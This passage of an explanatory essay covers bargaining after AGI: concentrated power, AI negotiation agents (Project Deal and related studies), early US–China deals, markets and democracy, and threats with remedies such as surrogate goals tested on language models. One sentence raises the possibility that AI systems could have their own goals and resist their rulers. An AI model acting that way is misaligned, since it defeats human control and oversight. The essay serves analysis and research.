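For now these groups need one another, which helps protect against any one of them dominating. MacAskill notes that chip factories take a long time to build, so the countries that supply chips would have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, though they might lose it later. If AI improved very quickly through better software alone, the project in charge could become something like a world government, because its board would decide whom the AI obeyed. A country or company that was briefly ahead could also make its lead permanent by seizing resources in space, such as the Sun's energy, only about a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

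Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power among the main obstacles to reaching a mostly-great future through trade, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds that view. If ten people chosen at random had all the power, there would be a 1% chance that at least one of them held it. With 1,000 people the chance would be 63%, and with 10,000 it would be almost certain. The people who end up with power will not be a random sample, and those who fight hardest for it may be less likely than average to want to promote whatever is in fact good. Distributing power widely also makes it easier to fund goods that many people value a little.

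### When AI agents haggle for people

Even if power stays widely distributed, some people may have better AI negotiators than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this on 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the bargaining without checking back with them. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 for every agent and twice with each person having a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees exchanged the actual goods from one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

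For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were roughly 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People did not seem to notice the difference, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices.

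Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Sellers with a weaker agent received about 9.5% less than sellers did when both agents were strong, and 14% less in the worst pairing. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more.

A more capable model does not always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When a weaker OpenAI model replaced a stronger one as the buyer, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%. Capability mattered more for avoiding contracts that lost money for one side, which the weakest models accepted 19% of the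 time and the strongest never accepted. Most of the variation in who gained came from how patient the instructions told each agent to be. This fits bargaining theory, because a party that can wait can turn down a poor offer.

Other models barely reacted to the strength of their position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), one house buyer had a growing family and no other houses to consider. Most models settled near the target price of $225,000 whether their position was strong or weak. Such an agent gives a desperate client some protection, but its successors may learn to exploit the other side's desperation.

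Delegation may not make outcomes more equal either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for AI negotiators than when they bargained directly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: giving everyone a basic level of service, and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. It adds that AI agents could help people stand up to the online platforms that now have so much power over them. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that patterns of use will be much harder to change once entrenched.

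Losing a tenth of the price matters to someone selling a house, but disagreement points can matter far more, because even a skilled negotiator can't win much for a client the other side doesn't need. In the earlier example, changing the disagreement points moved B's share from 50 galaxies to none.

### Making a deal before anyone is ahead

If the strongest party can eventually take everything, the others do best to bargain before anyone knows who that will be. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* makes this case for the United States and China, using the gamble between 10,000 units of resources and one unit. In its scenario, each country expects that one of them will gain a decisive advantage.

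Suppose each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase matters equally. Winning 10,000 units is then worth 4, and losing, which leaves 1 unit, is worth 0. An even gamble between them is worth only as much to each country as 100 guaranteed units, while an equal split would give each of them 5,000. The gains from a deal depend on each country's odds of winning.

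If p is the probability that the United States wins, it needs at least 10⁴ᵖ units to prefer a deal, and China needs at least 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The rest of the 10,000 units is the surplus from a deal. The last column of the table shows the result of applying Nash's rule to the same figures.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Nash split (US / China) |
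|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 / 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 8,850 / 1,150 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 9,375 / 625 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9,850 / 150 |

Both countries would accept an equal split as long as each one's odds of winning stayed between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, they could agree only to an unequal split, and once one side had clearly won, it would have no reason to share.

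Both sides should expect the surplus to shrink if they wait. Neither can predict which way its own estimate of the odds will move, since it would already have changed the estimate if it could. If the odds are even today and will be 90–10 in one side's favour next year, the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side is ahead. The expected surplus also falls when one side already leads. If the US has an 80% chance today, and this is equally likely to become 70% or 90%, the surplus falls from about 8,409 to an average of 7,685. The leader may want to wait anyway, because its leverage tends to grow, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

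The example assumes that both sides agree about the odds. A deal is still possible if both are fairly overconfident and each thinks its own chance is 90%. But if each thinks its chance is 95%, each will demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and there will be no deal.

The assumption of diminishing returns matters more. A leader with linear preferences would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the equal split. Most governments probably care much more about avoiding total defeat than about doubling an already vast territory, but a ruler who wanted as many galaxies as possible would have no reason to agree to the equal split.

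People with linear preferences could still gain from another kind of early deal, in which they insure others. Suppose two people will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability, and only one of them minds the risk. That person agrees to pay the other 30 units if they end up with 100, and to receive 8 if they end up with 10. The insurer's expected holdings rise from 55 units to 66. The cautious person also gains, because their original prospects were worth as much to them as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal raises that to 35.5.

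Bets on moral questions, like the one between Ava and Ben, offer limited gains. Someone who bets everything on a moral view with a 10% chance of being right would have at most about ten times their original resources if it is right. The gains from many people paying for something together could be far larger.

### Holding the winner to an early deal

No higher authority could make the United States or China share after winning. Even if they grew at the same pace, so that neither could win by cheating once, an agreement would hold only if each could detect and punish small violations and valued future cooperation above a quick gain. Past arms treaties met similar conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that both sides remained vulnerable and had less to gain from breaking the agreement.

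A deal could instead expire and require renewal, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. But both countries might then race to be stronger by the time of renewal. Each could also give an AI system the power to damage its own side if it broke the deal, though the other side would need some way to check that the system worked that way. Or the countries could merge some functions and come to depend on each other, much as European states did with trade and currency.

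Private deals also face a legal obstacle, because courts in common-law countries generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from rights that do not exist yet. If a government gave every citizen a claim to some stars, people might have no legal way to trade their claims before receiving them. Auctions would make advance deals easier, because people could set aside money now and use it to bid later. Auctions of radio spectrum have raised tens of billions of dollars in the United States, although the idea once seemed like a joke.

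Readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) suggested other deals in the discussion that followed. OscarD, worried about wars and threats between two rival powers in space, wanted the US and China to build one superintelligence together and give it a process for working out what is good. Michael Dickens replied that if the countries could cooperate that well, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

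The main objection to early deals is that people would make them before they had reflected. Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise they reasoned poorly, even given what they knew, than about those who regret losing a fair bet but might still think it was sensible. For example, someone might sell rights to distant stars without imagining what they could do with them. They could not work to earn the resources back if human labour no longer had any value. Societies don't let children sign long-term contracts for similar reasons, and adults facing an intelligence explosion may understand their choices little better than children do.

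Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties agree now only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people or AIs to work out the terms later. This would leave more time for reflection. But an early deal is valuable because it binds the winner before anyone knows who that will be, and vague principles would give the winner more room to interpret the deal in its own favour.

### Majorities, markets and votes

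When a group decides by majority vote, the majority doesn't need the minority's consent, so it may never bargain with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example that most rich countries criminalize distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs, though a minority values these drugs highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A future majority could ban the experiences or kinds of mind that are most valuable according to the correct moral view, simply because it found them distasteful. The people who wanted them might gladly have paid for permission, but the ban would give them no way to buy it.

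The timing of a bargain can matter as much as the rule. Suppose an ordinary person and an altruist start with nothing and divide 100 units. The ordinary person gets 100 points from the first unit and half a point from each one after that, while the altruist values every unit equally. Nash's rule gives the ordinary person one unit and the altruist 99. Now suppose they wait until both are rich, so that the ordinary person already has that first unit, and then divide 100 new ones. The ordinary person now values each new unit equally too, so Nash's rule gives each of them 50, which is 49 fewer for the altruist than in the earlier bargain.

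The most sustained defence of existing institutions is *Liberalism Forever*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib. They argue that markets under democratic government remain the best way to run the far future. They compare people who worry about AGI to Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to impoverish workers but did not foresee how growth, competition and the welfare state would change the outcome.

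Goldstein and Salib expect markets to keep most of their advantages. They argue that prices reveal information people cannot put into words, so even a superintelligent planner might lack it. If AI makes bargaining almost free, resources should end up with those who will pay most for them, whoever seized them first. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, but neither dominates its industry today. Goldstein and Salib also think groups with linear preferences would have more to trade than Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in computing, and together they would reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach.

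Specialisation would make everyone richer, but it wouldn't necessarily give people with the correct moral view a larger share of resources. If they owned a thousandth of all resources before, they would probably own about a thousandth of the larger total. The comparison with oil is imperfect, because inventors can find substitutes for oil but not for matter and energy in general. A being that owns nothing cannot bid for something, however much it needs it. Goldstein and Salib recognise that markets can be efficient without maximising welfare, and rely on democratic governments to redistribute.

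Goldstein and Salib base their case for democracy partly on what leaders need to do to stay in power. A dictator can pay off a few supporters privately, but a leader who needs millions of votes will find it cheaper to provide things that benefit everybody. Voters can also remove bad rulers, which becomes more valuable if rulers might live for thousands of years. Goldstein and Salib doubt that governments funded by AI would ignore their citizens as some oil states do. Those states own the oil, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners' cooperation. Goldstein and Salib expect voters who lost their wages to demand a large share of the new wealth and get it.

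All this assumes that elections still decide who governs. Goldstein and Salib note that no institution in history has been as dominant as permanent lock-in would require. But past rulers needed willing soldiers and workers, and AGI may remove that limit. Goldstein and Salib suggest two other possible limits. AI systems might have their own goals and resist their rulers, and new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous, but neither is an attractive basis for a stable democracy.

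If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create enough loyal voters to win an election. To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib propose denying the vote to AIs that merely serve particular people, limiting AIs' total share of the vote, or restricting how fast they can reproduce. Constitutional rights could protect humans from being outvoted and, in principle, minorities from bans on what they value.

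Goldstein and Salib allow that liberal institutions might fall far short of a near-best future and achieve only 10% of what is possible. They would still favour these institutions if nothing else did better.

### Whether to seek power oneself

Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay rejects the idea that it is best to gain as much power as possible yourself if the target is narrow and other people's reflection will lead them elsewhere. They compare a world in which almost nobody's values converge with one in which humans, aliens and AIs broadly agree after reflection.

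In the world without convergence, suppose you start with a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you had all of it. That fraction is larger than your share of power because you might influence major decisions or trade with others. If a lifetime of seeking power multiplied your share by 100, the future would be worth a millionth of that maximum, a gain of just under a millionth.

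Suppose that, in the world with broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential. You could match the power-seeker's gain by raising the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points, or by raising the value of a surviving future by slightly more than one millionth of its potential. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devoted their life to this work could do better.

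Their claim is plausible. If 10,000 people each raised the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points, together they would raise it by ten percentage points. A field of that size might achieve this if the risk is large, but the claim is hard to check because nobody could measure one member's contribution.

The comparison also leaves out how likely each world is. Someone who thinks a world without convergence is nine times as likely as a world with convergence would need to do nine times as much good in the world with convergence to break even. Those 10,000 people could not do that by improving the chance of survival, because they would have to add 90 percentage points to a chance that is already 80%. They could still do it by raising the value of a surviving future by about 11 points. On the other hand, Moorhouse and MacAskill favor the power-seeker by assuming a hundredfold increase.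 If only one attempt in 20 succeeded, the expected gain from seeking power would be about a twentieth as large.

The reply breaks down for people who already have a great deal of power, as Moorhouse and MacAskill admit in a footnote to the Forethought essay. Suppose someone holds a thousandth of all power and could increase it to a tenth. Even without trade, that would raise the value of the future, judged by their own values, by almost ten percentage points. To do as much good in a world where there is convergence, they would have to raise the value of a surviving future from 10% to about 22%. The head of a leading AI company or a great power might reasonably doubt that they could do that.

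These people's pursuit of power would do most to shut others out of the bargaining. Some of them may still have a selfish reason to share. If their wants have diminishing returns and they are not yet sure of winning, a guaranteed part of the future could be worth far more to them than a gamble on all of it. A leader with linear preferences and complete confidence in their own values would have no such reason, and others would have to stop that leader while those others still could.

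## Threats and what they do to the case for trade

In the deals described so far, a party that refused usually lost only the deal's benefits. Bargaining is more dangerous when one side can threaten to harm anyone who refuses.

### How a threat differs from a trade

Both sides of a trade expect to end up better off than if they had never met, but a threat leaves its target worse off whether or not the target gives in. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Either Bob loses the resources or the animals suffer, and in both cases he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

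Alice could instead threaten to withhold something, such as a favour that is easy for her but that Bob values highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about this, because a threat of harm usually gives more leverage for the same effort. But they note that the law today protects people far less against threats to withhold a large benefit than against threats of harm.

Bob's payment is an ordinary moral trade if Alice would have mistreated the animals anyway because it was the cheapest way to farm them. But Bob may be unable to tell whether she is extorting him, like Kaufman's homeowner with the neighbour's extra storey.

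### Choosing threats before bargaining

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory of bargaining to situations in which threats matter. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes his model as a game with two stages. First, each party independently chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and these choices set the disagreement point. The parties then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that point. Each therefore picks the threat that will give it the best final deal, given what the other is threatening.

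Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 galaxies, value every galaxy equally, and would have 20 each without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Now suppose Alice can commit to an act of cruelty if the talks fail. She would lose 5 galaxies by carrying it out, and Bob would consider it as bad as losing 25. Failure would then leave her with 15 and him at −5, so Nash's rule gives her 60 and him 40. Her gain of 10 is half the difference between his loss of 25 and her loss of 5. If Bob considered the cruelty as bad as losing 85 galaxies, he would end up with only 10, half of the 20 he would have had if they had never met.

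Bob may be able to make threats too. If his are just as effective, each of them does better by making a threat, whatever the other does, and the split returns to 50–50. This is the same deal they would get if neither made a threat, but a breakdown would now leave each of them at −10 instead of 20.

Nobody carries out a threat in this model, because both parties know everything relevant, can work out which deal the threats lead to, and prefer that deal to a breakdown. But the threat affects the deal only if Bob believes that Alice would carry it out. Doing so after he has refused would lose her 5 galaxies and gain her nothing, so she has to commit to it in advance. Nash assumed that parties could make such commitments. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal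 with each other repeatedly.

*Credible Commitments* describes several ways to make a threat believable, such as limiting one's own options or changing one's future payoffs. After AGI, people may have much stronger methods, and the technology that would make their contracts reliable could also make their threats credible. MacAskill expects that some groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, so that they would produce what others regard as bad unless those others paid them.

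### Why people carry out threats anyway

Real bargainers don't know everything about each other. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob would give up as many as 25 galaxies to prevent the cruelty, and a 20% chance that he would give up no more than 10. If Alice demands 9 galaxies, he will always give in. If she demands 20, he will give in 80% of the time, and otherwise she will have to spend 5 galaxies on carrying out the threat. The larger demand gains her 15 galaxies on average (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5), so she does better with it than with the smaller one, despite the 20% chance that she will have to carry out the threat. Bob can't solve this by telling her that he doesn't care much about animals, because he would have a reason to say so even if he cared a lot.

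People may also commit themselves before they know what others have done. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) studied bargaining tactics in settings from nuclear deterrence to a contest with a taxi driver over who goes first. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will win, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

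Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken in which, if one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. In the only equilibrium in which both drivers follow the same strategy, each dares one time in six, so they crash one time in 36. Crashes could be more common if each driver confidently expected the other to swerve.

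Reputation can also give a person a reason to carry out a threat, since later targets may refuse to give in to someone who has backed down before. In Abreu and Pearce's 2007 model, each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type who never settles for less than a fixed demand. Rational parties pretend to be stubborn, and each waits for the other to concede. A party can secure almost the whole share that Nash's theory predicts by insisting on it and carrying out the threat the theory prescribes until the other gives in. In an earlier, simpler model that they summarise, the parties usually agree with almost no delay if truly stubborn types are rare enough. Reputation might therefore cause only brief harm between two rational parties, but more if many people really were stubborn.

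Better information would prevent some of this harm. If Alice could read the goals of Bob's AI negotiator, she would know which demands he would refuse and would have no reason to make them. But she would also know the most he would concede.

### How little harm is enough

Suppose that a share t of all resources goes to executed threats, and everything else goes to the best possible use. If each unit of resources spent on harm counts w times as much as a unit spent on good, the value of the future, as a fraction of the best feasible value, is

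(1 − t) − w·t.

Forethought considers a case in which 1% of resources go to executed threats. If harms and goods weigh equally, the future still achieves 98% of the best feasible value. If harms weigh 100 times as much, the harm subtracts 100 percentage points from the 99 that the rest of the resources provide, and the future is slightly worse than nothing. At that weight, a future can be mostly great only if less than about 0.5% of resources go to executed threats. If the remaining resources achieved only a tenth of their potential, putting just 0.1% of resources into executed threats would cancel all of the good.

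Harms could weigh this heavily for several reasons. On some moral views, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. On others, there is a limit to how good things can get but no limit to how bad. Terrible experiences may also take far fewer resources to produce than equally intense good ones.

The calculation assumes that threateners choose the worst harms their resources can produce. They would have some reason to, because those harms give them the most leverage for the resources they use. But the 1% is only an illustration, and Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate how much people would spend on carrying out threats.

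Extortion could also ruin the future even if nobody carries out a threat. People with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to threaten anyone, and could lose most of their resources to those with fewer scruples.

Widely distributed power helps trade in other ways, but it may not help with threats. In the discussion of MacAskill's summary, Moorhouse suggested that the expected amount of harm, like the amount of good, could grow with the number of actors.

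### Which moral views can tolerate threats

How much damage executed threats do depends on which moral view is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether the view sets an upper limit on value, whether it gives much more weight to bads than to goods, and how it combines the two. A view can count goods and bads jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods and valuing what is left, or separately, by valuing each and adding the results. If g is the amount of good, b the amount of bad, and v a function that levels off as the good increases, joint counting gives v(g − b) and separate counting gives v(g) + v(−b).

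*No Easy Eutopia*, the essay before *Convergence and Compromise* in the series, illustrates the difference with a civilisation that has settled 10²² stars. Suppose a happy society around a single star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on value, and one star's worth of this civilisation's resources produces bads while the rest produces goods. On joint counting, the bads hardly matter, and the civilisation comes very close to the limit. On separate counting, even if bads weigh no more than goods, they cancel at least half of the greatest value that goods could have, so the future isn't mostly great. Executed threats that used 1% of resources would take up 10²⁰ stars' worth.

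The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column covers the case where threats that are carried out use a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| If the correct view has... | With executed threats | Without threats |
|---|---|---|
| An upper limit, joint counting, bads not much heavier than goods | Likely | Likely |
| An upper limit, joint counting, much heavier bads | Unlikely | Likely |
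| An upper limit, separate counting | Unlikely; worth zero at best, and probably less than zero if bads have no similar limit | Likely |
| No upper limit, bads not much heavier than goods | Uncertain; plausible only if other groups' goals happen to be unusually compatible with it | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| No upper limit, much heavier bads | Unlikely | Unlikely, with the same exception |

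In the second and third rows, trade leads to a good future only if there are no threats. In the last two rows, trade falls short even without threats because groups with linear preferences have to compete for resources, and threats could make the result much worse.

The first row is the only one in which trade remains a reliable route despite threats, and *No Easy Eutopia* gives reasons to doubt that kind of view. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of bads that exactly cancel a much larger number of galaxies of goods. On joint counting, adding one happy society around a single star could take this future from no better than extinction to mostly-great, which seems strange. The essay suggests that, among views that set an upper limit on value, separate counting with no meaningful lower limit is perhaps the least implausible kind.

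The optimistic verdict for separate counting without threats also needs qualification. If one star's worth of bads is enough to prevent a mostly-great future, then cruelty, neglect or excessive punishment could do it even without threats. People would still have to eliminate almost all of these other sources of harm.

### Banning threats or refusing to pay

Most countries already have laws against extortion and blackmail, and courts may refuse to enforce a contract signed under duress. But these laws don't rule out every threat that could destroy value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that an objective line would be very hard to draw. If Alice may legally treat the animals however she likes, a court would have to decide whether she really wanted to mistreat them or only wanted Bob's money.

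A ban on threats also needs support from people who could gain by making them. If Alice and Bob have equally effective threats, both should welcome a ban, because each would still get 50 galaxies and have less to fear if bargaining broke down. If only Alice has a threat, she would get 10 fewer galaxies under a ban. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that bans threats, or whether it would last.

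Bob could instead adopt a policy of never giving in. If Alice believes he will keep to it, she can only lose resources by threatening him. He doesn't have to refuse every time. If she demands 20 galaxies and would spend 5 on carrying out the threat, she loses on average if he gives in less than 20% of the time. But she might not believe him, or might have committed herself before he announced the policy. If he then refused and she carried out the threat, the animals would suffer.

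### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals, which aim to make threats harmless when carried out, without requiring anyone to stop making them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed the agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

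Alice has no reason to oppose this arrangement, because it leaves her bargaining position as strong as before. Bob also doesn't have to work out how likely she was to threaten him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum not to.

The plan assumes that Alice is exactly as reluctant to burn the money as to run the advertisements, counting both the expense and her scruples. Someone who would hesitate to ruin a business might be willing to threaten to burn cash, and so make more threats. Alice must also believe that the agent cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to the original one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. But if she didn't understand the arrangement and made the original threat anyway, the agent would be more likely to refuse, and Bob would suffer the harm.

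Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tried to make models give in to both equally often. Explaining the goal and telling a model to adopt it worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the message as the equivalent ordinary threat, then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals.

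Training a model on examples worked about as well, but had more side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threats, the trained models' choices shifted by about nine percentage points, compared with one to five points under the three-step method. The researchers could train only GPT-3.5, a very old model. Every scenario also offered just two responses, giving in or refusing, while targets in real disputes have other options. Bob might answer negative advertisements with positive ones of his own, though it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

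If surrogate goals worked after AGI, they could prevent most of the harm from executed threats. In the earlier example, harms weigh 100 times as much as goods, and threateners use 1% of resources to cause harm. If they wasted that 1% instead, the future would achieve 99% of the best feasible value rather than being slightly worse than nothing. But surrogate goals would not reduce extortion, because Bob's agent would still give in as often as before.

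### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement guaranteed to make at least one party better off and nobody worse off, however the parties would have behaved without it. The guarantee is useful in Chicken, where each driver may expect the other to swerve. In that case, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each has a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

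In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, the players agree to replace Chicken with a symbolic version. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, having committed beforehand to an outcome for each combination. The numbers below give the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| What the players choose | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
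| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players can achieve these payoffs because the second player has another option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Without an agreement, the second player would never concede, since swerving is always better for them. But if they agree to concede, the first player can give back part of the 8, for example 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and otherwise has them both swerve, which averages −2 each.

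Every payoff in the new game is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged. Players who would have dared one time in six should still do so. Whatever they choose, neither does worse than in the original game, so they can accept the new game without agreeing on who would have won.

This reasoning assumes that the players can make binding joint commitments, know each other's payoffs and will play two games with the same structure in the same way. They also need a way to make every outcome better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements much more common in randomly generated games. Players could also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, which would make an improvement possible in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility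 Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes that each side use a computer program that switches to a better outcome whenever the two sides' original choices would lead to a wasteful one.

Like surrogate goals, these agreements preserve each side's bargaining position. The player who dares while the other swerves still gets the larger share, so safe improvements can make conflict less destructive without making the terms fairer.

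### Why there is so little public research

Moorhouse and MacAskill think threats are an important subject but have not studied it in depth, and their essay refers readers to only two other discussions, one of them Baumann's. They say public writing on threats is very limited, partly because learning about the subject can sometimes make threats more likely, so researchers are reluctant to share their work widely.

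Much of the public work on safe Pareto improvements comes from a few people. Oesterheld co-wrote the founding paper, the recent work with Sauerberg, and the language-model study. The researchers on that study knew of no earlier experiments on the idea.
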